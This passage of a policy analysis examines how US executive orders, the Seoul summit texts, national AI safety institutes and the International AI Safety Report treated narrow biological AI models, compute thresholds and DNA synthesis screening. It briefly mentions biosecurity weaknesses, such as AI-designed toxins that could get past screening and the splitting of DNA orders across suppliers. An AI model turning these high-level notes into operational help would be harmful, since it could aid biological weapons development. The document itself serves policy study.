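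A well-funded research group could afford to train a model at the threshold of 10²³ operations. Anderljung and colleagues had estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $100 million or more, and at that rate 10²³ would cost about $100,000. At the higher rate that Moulange and colleagues calculated for the protein model RoseTTAFold, it would cost about $2.7 million. RoseTTAFold itself fell below the threshold by a factor of at least 270.

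### Models near the threshold

In January 2024 Epoch AI published a survey of nearly a hundred biological sequence models, partly to find out which ones the order would affect. Of the 46 systems whose training compute it plotted, only xTrimoPGLM-100B was above the threshold of 10²³ operations. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold, including Meta's protein model ESM2-15B.

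Epoch built its list from published papers, leaderboards and popular downloads, so it could easily have missed a private company's unpublished model, but the survey gives a fair idea of public research. Nearly all existing work fell below the threshold, though the leading groups might soon reach it. Epoch estimated that the compute used to train biological models had been growing eight to tenfold a year. At that pace, the successor to a model trained with 2 × 10²² operations would pass the threshold within about a year.

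An American model passed the threshold in June 2024, when the start-up EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, which generates new proteins. According to Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3*, training took "1 trillion teraflops", or 10²⁴ operations in total, which is ten times the threshold. The announcement described this as more compute than any other known biology model had used. It is less than twice the figure for xTrimoPGLM-100B a year earlier, so the largest models grew much more slowly over that year than Epoch's general trend would suggest, though this comparison is based on only two models.

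ESM3 also shows a difficulty with the words "biological sequence data". Its developers trained it on the sequences, structures and functions of proteins. The threshold presumably covered it, since sequences were central to its training, but the developer of a model trained mostly on three-dimensional structures could have argued that the threshold did not apply. The small chemistry model was outside the category because it worked with drug-like molecules.

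The word "primarily" left a larger gap. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, took more than 10²³ operations to train, and its training data included large collections of protein and gene sequences. Epoch thought the biological threshold probably did not apply to it because most of the data was text. Epoch also cited a version of the language model LLaMA that researchers had fine-tuned on instructions about proteins.

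Epoch considered a hypothetical language model trained on 10 trillion tokens with 10²⁵ operations. Its training data could include all the known protein sequences, about 7 billion with an average length of 200 amino acids, which come to roughly 1.4 trillion tokens. Proteins would make up only 14 per cent of the data, so the model would not be "primarily" biological, and it would be well below the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Yet training on the proteins alone would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, 14 times the biological threshold.

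A rule that counted only the operations spent on biological data would close this gap. It would also cover general-purpose models whose developers had no particular interest in biology, since a large enough model can spend more than 10²³ operations on biological data even if that data is a small share of its training set. The drafters may have wanted to avoid that, but the order doesn't explain the choice.

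### A threshold that its only known model escaped

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, developed xTrimoPGLM-100B. The US government very probably could not have made them report on it.

The order did not state which countries' companies had to report. The Commerce Department's later draft rule limited the duty to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Tsinghua and BioMap would have qualified only if they had developed the model through an American subsidiary or with people in the United States. The timing also made the order less likely to apply, since most of the training took place before Biden signed it.

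Another provision, section 4.2(c), told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models. It was meant to address malicious cyber activity, and its interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations, with no lower one for biology. A Chinese laboratory could have rented American chips to train a protein model at six times the biological threshold, and the cloud company would not have had to report it under this provision.

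An American laboratory that downloaded a foreign model was not developing one, so it probably had nothing to report either. This matters in biology because anyone could download the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's survey.

The order's biological threshold therefore applied to no known American model when Biden signed it. The threshold could still be useful, because the government wanted information about plans as well as finished models, and ESM3, an American model above the threshold, followed within eight months. But the field's largest model came from another country, so a US reporting rule could give the government only a partial view of the field.

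### The Commerce Department's draft rule

The Commerce Department first sent a compulsory survey, on 26 January 2024, to companies it had identified as developing potential dual-use foundation models. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. The rule would require developers to notify the department every quarter of any large training runs planned for the next six months, and to answer its follow-up questions within 30 days.

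The text of the proposed rule left out the separate threshold for biological models. Reporting would apply to "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". The department mentioned the lower threshold once, in the explanation printed before the rule, where it said it would deal with biological models above 10²³ operations "in a separate survey". It did not set a date for that survey or describe its questions.

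| | Definition in section 3(k) | Interim thresholds, October 2023 | Draft rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-class language model | Probably, if it performed well enough at dangerous tasks | No, at about a fifth of the general threshold | No |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Doubtful, because it is useful only in biology | Large enough, but its developers were in China | No |
| Small chemistry model | No | No | No |

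The department did not explain why it separated biology from the rest. One possible reason is the effect on small organisations, which US agencies have to consider when they write rules. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and described all of them as "well-resourced technology companies". On that basis it certified that the rule would not significantly affect small organisations. With a threshold of 10²³, it would have had to consider start-ups and also universities, because the draft defined "company" to include academic institutions and research centres.

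The legal basis may also have played a part. The Defense Production Act concerns American industry's ability to supply what national defence needs. The department justified the rule mainly by the value of AI in military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and that justification is harder to apply to a protein model. It could have cited vaccines or biodefence, but in its national defence argument it mentions biology only when discussing red-team tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

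A separate survey was reasonable, because questions about weight security and cyberattacks make little sense for a laboratory that intends to publish its model, and a survey written for biology could have asked what pathogen data the developers had used. But a survey is easier to postpone than a regulation. The rule was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the threshold for biological models after less than 15 months. Trump's June 2026 order on testing frontier models instead provided for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to select the models, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*.

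### The weapons provisions and the National Academies study

Section 4.4 of the order gave agencies several tasks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". None of these tasks depended on how much compute was used to train a model, so they could include small systems below the thresholds.

The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make such weapons. The resulting report to the president was to identify which types of model posed a risk and recommend how to oversee their training, publication and use. In principle, this was a better way than a compute threshold to decide which narrow systems mattered, because officials could start from the threat and work back to the models.

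The order also required the Secretary of Defense to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on science. The study was to cover "generative AI models trained on biological data", the security implications of the government's own biological datasets, and the use of AI to reduce biological risks. According to the National Academies' description of the task, the study committee focused on biological threats that could spread from person to person and cause an epidemic or pandemic.

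The study outlasted the order. Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, announced the results on 14 March 2025, almost two months after the revocation. In the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the committee asked what biological tools added to an attacker's existing capabilities, and gave a different answer for each of three uses:

| Use | What tools could do in early 2025 | Likely scale of harm |
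|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other simple biomolecules | Design new toxins, or rebuild known ones from different amino acids | Local |
| Making an existing pathogen more virulent | Possibly predict some specific features connected with virulence | Could reach an epidemic, but the tools were limited |
| Designing a new virus from scratch | Nothing available could do this | The greatest potential harm |

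The main obstacle to the second and third uses was a lack of good data. Virulence and transmission depend on networks of interacting genes and on evolutionary pressure, and the committee found too little good data for a model to learn about them. It knew of no dataset that could be used to train a model to design a virus. An attacker would also have to make and test the design, though the committee expected automated laboratories to make this easier.

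These judgements concern the tools of early 2025, and biological models have advanced since. The committee expected this, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials would watch for specific developments and act if they occurred. For example, if researchers established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the government should test whether models could use them to predict or design virulence. If a model could reliably generate a new virus able to replicate, the government should assess the risk that someone would use it for a weapon.

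This approach implies a criticism of the 10²³ threshold, though the committee did not say so. If the availability of data is the best early sign of a new capability, a rule based on compute measures the wrong thing. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 200,000 experimentally determined ones in a public database, a very small number for AI. A similarly careful collection of data on how viruses spread might make a model dangerous even if it was trained with modest compute. Conversely, a developer can use a great deal of compute to train a model on sequences that have little to do with disease. Epoch AI noted that only 2 per cent of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from viruses, and only some of those viruses cause disease.

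A compute threshold is still easy to apply. A developer can work out in an afternoon whether a planned model will exceed 10²³ operations. Experts would have to judge whether a new dataset contains "clear associations" with virulence, and they may disagree. Someone also has to notice the dataset first. The two approaches would work well together, with compute as a crude trigger for reporting and the reporting questions mainly about data.

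The committee's other recommendations show why restricting data would be controversial. It wanted the government to fund more and better biological datasets, make them public, and fund new AI tools trained on them, since vaccines and treatments depend on the same knowledge. To address the resulting risk, it recommended weighing the benefits and harms of particular research and continuing to test what models could do.

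### DNA screening after the order

Section 4.4 also covered the screening of DNA orders, which many suppliers already did voluntarily. The order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a screening framework for suppliers. Agencies that funded life-science research would then require the scientists they supported to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. Suppliers would declare their own compliance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explained that suppliers should check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) in an order, and a stretch of that length can encode about 66 amino acids. Changes to this requirement were due in October 2026.

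According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, scientists with federal funding would probably have to check their suppliers from 26 April 2025. By then Trump had revoked the order that led to the framework. On 5 May he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which kept the link between funding and screening but gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health department's emergency preparedness office, carried a notice that a new version would follow.

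Screening was the main part of Biden's biosecurity programme that Trump renewed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* traced the funding requirement from Biden's revoked order to Trump's order and then to his administration's AI Action Plan, which also called for enforcement instead of voluntary statements by suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributed the policy's political momentum to bipartisan support on national security grounds, the industry's wish for legal requirements, and several biosecurity incidents. The developers who would have had to report on biological models gave that requirement no comparable support.

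The replacement took much longer than 90 days. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) still could not determine whether a new framework existed. The White House finally issued one on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it is considerably stricter than the 2024 framework:

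- Suppliers to federally funded scientists must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, using screening software that NIST has verified.
- They must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
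- Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays the reactions three American specialists gave *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but warned that an attacker could order fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the new rules would not cover many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without making it from scratch.

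Gronvall also worried that the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins was more hopeful about its reach, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the American standard without any treaty. Whether they do depends on how many customers the standard covers, and privately funded laboratories and companies can still buy from suppliers that do no screening.

How well screening works also depends partly on biological design tools. The National Academies found that existing tools could design toxins that might get past screening, as many experts interviewed by Carter and colleagues in 2023 had expected. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore wants Congress to pass a law that would have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences and would cover every supplier, whether or not the customer has federal money. Bills on screening were before both chambers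 in November 2026.

A group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology firms had asked Congress for mandatory screening that June. The Congressional Research Service noted that the proposed duties would apply to companies that make DNA, not to biological design tools or the AI models behind them.

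## The Seoul summit, the safety institutes and the later summits

The narrow AI clause appeared only at the Bletchley summit. Governments and companies agreed four texts in Seoul six months later, in May 2024, and none mentions narrow AI. The Paris and New Delhi summits did not restore the clause. But the British and American safety institutes began working on biological models during the same period, so the diplomatic wording does not reliably show what officials were studying.

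### The texts agreed in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement the next day. China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, signed neither.

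The leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), mentions frontier AI in only one sentence, which recognises the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy it. The declaration does not define the term. It probably means general-purpose AI, because the same sentence refers to a set of company commitments, issued that day, which define frontier AI that way. The Bletchley definition, which includes "relevant specific narrow AI", is also a possible reading, since the signatories said they were building on Bletchley. The declaration does not mention biology.

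The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is more detailed. It begins with the risks of "current and frontier AI models or systems". A protein-design tool that scientists already use is a current model, so the statement's general appeal for transparency and accountability covers it. The more specific plans, including frameworks for managing risk, outside evaluations and thresholds for severe risk, concern only frontier AI, which again is not defined.

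The ministers were more precise about what makes a system hazardous than the Bletchley Declaration, which had named biotechnology as an area of concern. They said a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They applied this test only to frontier models, though it might have covered the small chemistry model if they had applied it to all AI. The words "non-state actors" also leave out a government weapons programme with a good design tool, which was one of Sandbrink's worries.

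Risk assessments can still cover biological tools indirectly. The ministers wanted assessments to consider "the broader system into which an AI model may be integrated", so an evaluator could examine a language model connected to a protein-design program. The assessment would then cover the program as part of a frontier system, but not a trained scientist's use of the program without the language model.

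### The company commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The text, preserved in the AI policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is the only one of the four that defines frontier AI. The term means "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can handle many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best existing models.

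This is almost word for word the definition in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* of September 2023, which predates the Bletchley negotiations. The new version drops "today's" before "most advanced models" and adds "or systems", which helps to cover a language model with tools attached. The British introduction went on to include some narrow AI, but the commitments exclude it, since their references to AI "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only".

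| Text | Definition of frontier AI | Narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrow AI | Included if relevant and potentially harmful |
| Seoul Declaration | None | Not mentioned |
| Seoul ministerial statement | None | Not mentioned |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | General-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the best | Excluded |

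The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined them the following February, just before the Paris summit.

Some of these companies also made biological models. Google DeepMind had announced AlphaFold 3 less than two weeks before the Seoul summit, and Meta had published the protein model ESM2. Nvidia helped the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, develop Evo 2, a large model of DNA that came out within two weeks of Nvidia's signing. Under the definition, the commitments cover none of these models, so a company could release a protein-design tool without any assessment and still keep every promise it made in Seoul.

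No company devoted mainly to biological models signed. BioMap, which had co-developed xTrimoPGLM, is not on the list. EvolutionaryScale launched only in June 2024, so its absence in May means little, but it was not among the companies added in February 2025 either.

The commitments would have been awkward for most makers of biological tools. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework that set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explained how it would keep its models below them. It would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below the thresholds. It also promised to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders, and to consider evaluations by outsiders and its home government where appropriate. A company with a safety team, a series of similar products and control over its own servers can do all this, but a university laboratory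 often publishes its weights with its papers and so has little to protect. Applying the thresholds would also require testing for dangerous capabilities, and Halstead had pointed out that testing design tools in this way can itself be dangerous.

A company's management can also make promises for all its research teams, while a professor usually cannot do so for a whole university. Even the large companies were slow to publish their policies. In its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies among the 20 signatories as of December 2025.

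More than a hundred scientists who design proteins had adopted voluntary commitments by October 2024, according to NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). This partly answers Tim Fist's warning of July 2023 that such pledges would be nearly impossible to arrange for narrow systems. The scientists signed as individuals, though, so the commitments don't bind their universities or employers.

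### The British institute

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the document that founded the UK government's institute that November, covers narrow AI more clearly than the Bletchley Declaration does. The institute's scope includes highly capable general-purpose models, as well as AI designed for a specific task "if the narrow system has high potential for harm". The government added that this matched the scope of the summit.

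The declaration's closing test, about matching or exceeding the most advanced models, is ambiguous. The British government, which had chaired the summit, restated the scope without requiring narrow systems to meet that test. This supports the reading that the test applied only to general-purpose models. The government did not explain how high the potential for harm had to be.

Even so, most of the founding document is about general-purpose models. The institute's evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", which leading companies had promised. It had no similar arrangement with makers of biological tools, but it hardly needed one because anyone could download many of them. The government explicitly included open-source systems in the institute's remit. The institute was to inform regulation, but it had no power to regulate and no responsibility for decisions about release.

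In March 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked the institute to assess the risks of biological tools. The Centre argued that efforts to deal with biological misuse of frontier models had already begun, but that biological tools would probably need different measures because they are narrow and specialised.

The institute has published little on the subject since. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Our Research Agenda*, published under the new name, lists "dual-use science" among six areas of risk. It describes the institute's research on cyberattacks and crime at length but omits the details of its work on dual-use science. The institute explained that its work was too sensitive to publish in full, so the omission is weak evidence that it neglected biological tools.

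The institute's published work on biology mostly concerns language models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported the institute's finding that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Models were also better than experts with doctorates at helping people fix failed experiments. These results are relevant to Sandbrink's fear that more people would be able to do what experts can, but they do not show how much a specialised tool adds to what an expert can do.

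Job advertisements show the work on specialised tools more clearly. One, online by May 2025 and reposted on Jobijoba as *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models*, appears to come from the institute. The job involved evaluating "frontier biological models" and writing code to test protein design and structure prediction. Here "frontier" means the best models within one field, a meaning that the Seoul commitments had excluded.

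The second advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, had a deadline of 6 September 2026 and is more specific. The researcher would lead studies of the risky capabilities of specialised biological models, including systems that predict molecular structures or generate new designs. One task is to find out whether good results on a computer carry over to the laboratory, a question the toxic-molecule experiment of 2022 left open, using published experiments, expert review and sometimes outside laboratories. Another is to investigate whether access controls, monitoring or changes to a model can reliably limit dangerous capabilities.

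The institute was recruiting for this work more than two years after the Seoul summit, and it planned to expand its chemical and biological research greatly over the following year. The advertisement shows only what the institute intended to do, and it may not have filled the post or obtained any results.

### The American institute and its successor

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, went further in public than its British counterpart. On 4 October 2024 it asked for comments on the safety of "chem-bio AI models". NIST defined these as AI models that help with the "analysis, prediction, or generation of novel chemical or biological sequences, structures, or functions".

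This definition depends only on what a model works on, not on its size, generality or danger. It covers xTrimoPGLM, AlphaFold and the small chemistry model. NIST's examples also include automated laboratories and tools for designing viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells). Read literally, the definition might include a language model that is good at biology, but the institute treated language models as a separate kind of system that could operate the specialised ones. A definition this broad would be a poor basis for regulation because it covers much harmless science, but it did little harm in a request for information.

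The institute asked some of the questions that the summit documents had passed over:

- How can anyone evaluate a model built for legitimate purposes that might also produce harmful designs?
- Would one method of testing work for different types of model, or does each type need its own?
- Which datasets would be most dangerous if someone used them to fine-tune an existing model?
- What new risks arise when a language model operates a specialised model, or when several specialised models work together?
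- Could the models weaken DNA screening, and could they also strengthen it?

In its reply, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) described itself as an organisation focused on general-purpose AI "rather than specialized chem-bio AI models", and commented mainly on how the two interact. The companies that had made the best-known safety commitments thus left most questions about specialised models to others.

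The comment period closed on 3 December 2024, less than seven weeks before President Trump took office. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information* (2024), reports no outcome, and NIST does not seem to have published a summary of the replies.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted his statement that it would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biology therefore remained a subject of its work under the new administration, but it is less clear whether narrow biological tools did. A House Science Committee briefing for a hearing (2026) described CAISI as testing "the most advanced American and foreign AI models".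 The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that the administration's AI Action Plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier systems in partnership with their developers.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommended that CAISI also evaluate the leading biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from other agencies and foreign institutes. This suggests that such tests were not yet routine. The paper also warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts at CAISI and NIST threatened the expertise needed for this work.

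Some work on AI design tools continued elsewhere in NIST, where a programme on DNA screening also looks for ways to reduce the tools' risks, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk biological research that applies when scientists plan to make a dangerous agent they designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of design models, unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved. American policy thus restricts making a designed agent much more than it restricts the design software.

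### The network of institutes

The Seoul leaders' annex led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations.

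ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three initial priorities for the network: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessments for advanced AI systems. None mentions narrow AI or biological tools. The second priority could cover protein models, since some, such as xTrimoPGLM, are foundation models, but the network's first joint tests were of language models.

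The annex, a statement of intent by the AI Seoul Summit (2024), has a weak link to the Bletchley clause. It acknowledges the British chair's Bletchley statement on safety testing, which relied on the declaration's description of frontier AI. Nobody seems to have relied on this chain of references.

The membership might have suited joint work on biological tools. The institutes could have shared the cost of laboratory tests and agreed how to handle results too dangerous to publish. But sharing such results among ten governments is itself risky, and some of the new institutes had no biology specialists.

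### Paris and New Delhi

The ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop proposals on risk thresholds and dangerous capabilities before the next summit. France held that summit in Paris in February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Its closing statement dealt mainly with access to AI, competition, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. The statement welcomed the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, but it set no thresholds, did not define frontier AI and had no clause on narrow AI.

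The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement. The British government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Biological weapons would be one such question, but the government did not mention narrow AI.

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 shifted the focus further towards development. The United States, China and the United Kingdom all endorsed its declaration, which lists secure and trustworthy AI alongside access to AI resources, skills, economic growth, science and energy efficiency. The declaration does not restore the Bletchley clause either. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

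We can infer little about attitudes to narrow AI in particular from the missing clause in the declarations after Seoul. The Bletchley declaration had included narrow AI in its definition of the frontier, and these later declarations were no longer organised around the frontier. The omission at Seoul is more informative, because governments there still wrote at length about severe risks from frontier models.

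### Stated and inferred reasons

The Seoul texts don't explain the omission, and no official involved appears to have done so publicly. Any explanation has to be inferred from what governments and companies were doing at the time.

The absence of a clause on narrow AI is easiest to explain in the company commitments. The UK government presented them in a press release as building on earlier agreements, including the US voluntary commitments and the G7 code. The US commitments were written for developers of general-purpose models, and the companies most likely to sign in Seoul also developed such models. A clause on narrow AI would have complicated the commitments without bringing in the laboratories that make most biological tools.

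This explanation is weaker for the ministerial statement, which no company had to sign. The ministers could have added a sentence about specialised systems without creating any new duty. They may have copied their vocabulary from the commitments. The wider agenda, which put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, may also have left less room for detail, though the ministers included several paragraphs on frontier AI. As at Bletchley, no prominent group was campaigning for biological tools to be included.

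Officials may also have decided to handle biological tools in a separate, more technical process, which would be consistent with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's argument for different measures. The timing fits, since the American request for comments came less than five months after Seoul. But the request does not mention the summit, and no government is known to have announced such a division of labour.

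Governments are much less likely to have concluded that narrow tools were safe. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, had founded its institute only six months earlier and included hazardous narrow AI in its scope. The United States signed both Seoul texts and then warned, in the October request, that chemical and biological models might help someone design more virulent pathogens or agents that evade existing defences.

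Organisations outside government also continued their work. In 2023 Carter and colleagues had left open which biological tools to restrict and how to verify their users. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) addresses both questions with risk levels for the tools, criteria for legitimate users, and guidance on checking identities. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which in 2024 had largely left specialised models to others, published its brief on agents that use such models. The brief concentrates on tools that contribute materially to biological design, engineering or experiment planning.

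The British government's largest recent announcement in this area is for a defensive project, a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promised it up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments.

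## The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, the UK government commissioned a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier AI". Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work, and the other experts had full discretion over its contents. They wrote all three editions to date about general-purpose AI, although the Bletchley Declaration's description of "frontier AI" had included some narrow AI. But they defined "general-purpose AI" broadly enough to include several biological models that other documents called narrow, and their sections on biological weapons also discuss more specialised tools.

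### How each edition defined its scope

The first edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. Its 75 contributors included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN, which helped shape the scope. The report counted a model as general-purpose if it could perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks, even if they were all within one field, "like structural biology".

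The writers then set aside narrow AI, which they described as AI trained for "a very limited task". They explained that they had little time, that general-purpose AI had progressed fastest, and that its risks were "less studied and understood". They added that narrow AI could also be very important for safety, and that they would use relevant evidence about it.

Lack of time was a good reason, since the group had only about six months. The point about less-studied risks is fair for the interim report's examples of narrow AI risks, which were biased hiring decisions, car crashes, harmful medical recommendations and autonomous weapons. Researchers had worked on all of these for years, and the interim report noted that other forums dealt with such topics. The point does not apply to biological design tools. A few studies had tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack,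 but Halstead knew of no published assessment of the tools' risks. The interim report's reasons therefore justify leaving out everyday harm from narrow AI much better than leaving out narrow AI with dangerous capabilities.

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors. It excludes narrow AI in almost the same sentence, but it no longer mentions a lack of time, and it states that the scope of future reports was still undecided.

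The report also made the definition of general-purpose AI more specific. It required a model to perform "sufficiently distinct tasks" within its field, but did not explain how distinct. Its stated focus was general-purpose AI at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, with GPT-4o, AlphaFold 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro as examples. AlphaFold 3 cannot hold a conversation or write a computer program, so it meets this standard only when compared with other models in its own field. The Bletchley Declaration's closing test had left open which models to use for comparison, and the report in effect answered that question by including AlphaFold 3.

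The International AI Safety Report also classed AlphaFold 2 as general-purpose AI, because researchers had fine-tuned it to predict how proteins interact, to find where small molecules bind, and to design ring-shaped protein fragments. Fifteen months earlier, the British discussion paper for the summit had listed AlphaFold as an example of powerful narrow AI. The report acknowledged "substantial debate" about when a model trained on scientific data becomes general-purpose.

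Two shorter updates in late 2025 covered the same subject. In the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), Bengio described the series as a guide to risks from general-purpose AI and said recent advances had created new challenges in areas including biological risks. The second update was about risk management and technical safeguards, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

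The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. To explain this narrower focus, it quotes the Bletchley Declaration's statement that particular safety risks arise at the frontier. It omits the rest of that sentence, which counts some narrow AI as part of the frontier.

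The statement of scope no longer explicitly excludes narrow AI. Instead, the glossary contrasts narrow AI with general-purpose AI, and gives ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples of narrow AI. It describes frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI".

The 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of general-purpose AI is inconsistent on biology. The report defines general-purpose AI by its range of tasks and contrasts it with AI that specialises in a single function or domain. Yet its table of general-purpose systems includes four models that specialise in biology: AlphaFold 3, Amplify, CellFM and Evo 2. A note explains that the report includes such models because people can adapt them to many tasks. The table also includes the image generator DALL·E 3, another of the British government's 2023 examples of narrow AI.

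### Biological tools in the three editions

The interim report by Bengio et al. made the same distinction as Sandbrink, between widening access to knowledge and raising the ceiling on what anyone can do. It discussed narrow tools in a single paragraph, as part of the second of these. It explained that these tools affected the risk regardless of the report's scope, and that general-purpose systems could also operate them.

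According to that paragraph, narrow tools could already redesign proteins, generate new ones, suggest plausible toxic molecules and predict which mutations would help a virus escape immunity. Many were widely available, which made safeguards difficult. In a later, more reassuring passage, the report added that the tools still required specialist expertise, that their outputs needed extensive laboratory checks, and that developers had connected few of them to language models. The report gave no figures for these claims. It left out chemical risks because there was too little scientific work on them, although the best-known demonstration of a dangerous narrow system came from chemistry.

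The January 2025 edition covers chemical weapons as well and has numbers for the tools. A chart of recent progress has six measures for language models, four for general-purpose biological models and one for specialised models:

- AlphaFold 3 raised the accuracy of predictions about how proteins bind to small molecules from 42 to 90 per cent. Both medicines and chemical weapons can work through such binding.
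- EVEscape, the specialised model, predicted 66 per cent of the mutations that became common in the COVID-19 virus, against 17 per cent for earlier models.

These figures measure scientific ability, and a vaccine developer would want the same improvements. The International AI Safety Report warned that a lack of standard tests limited comparisons, and that assessing design tools properly meant making and testing what they designed. Treaty obligations and the danger of an accident restrict such experiments.

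EVEscape shows how hard it can be to separate specialised from general-purpose AI. The International AI Safety Report classes it as specialised but also notes that it relies on a foundation model of DNA. Under the report's definition, a system built on a general-purpose model is itself general-purpose, so EVEscape would be too if the DNA model qualifies.

The International AI Safety Report explained why the safeguards used on chatbots do not work for biological models. The dangerous outputs are too varied to define for a content filter, and they overlap heavily or completely with the useful ones. Some developers left pathogen data out of training, but other researchers later fine-tuned the models on dangerous viral sequences for beneficial purposes.

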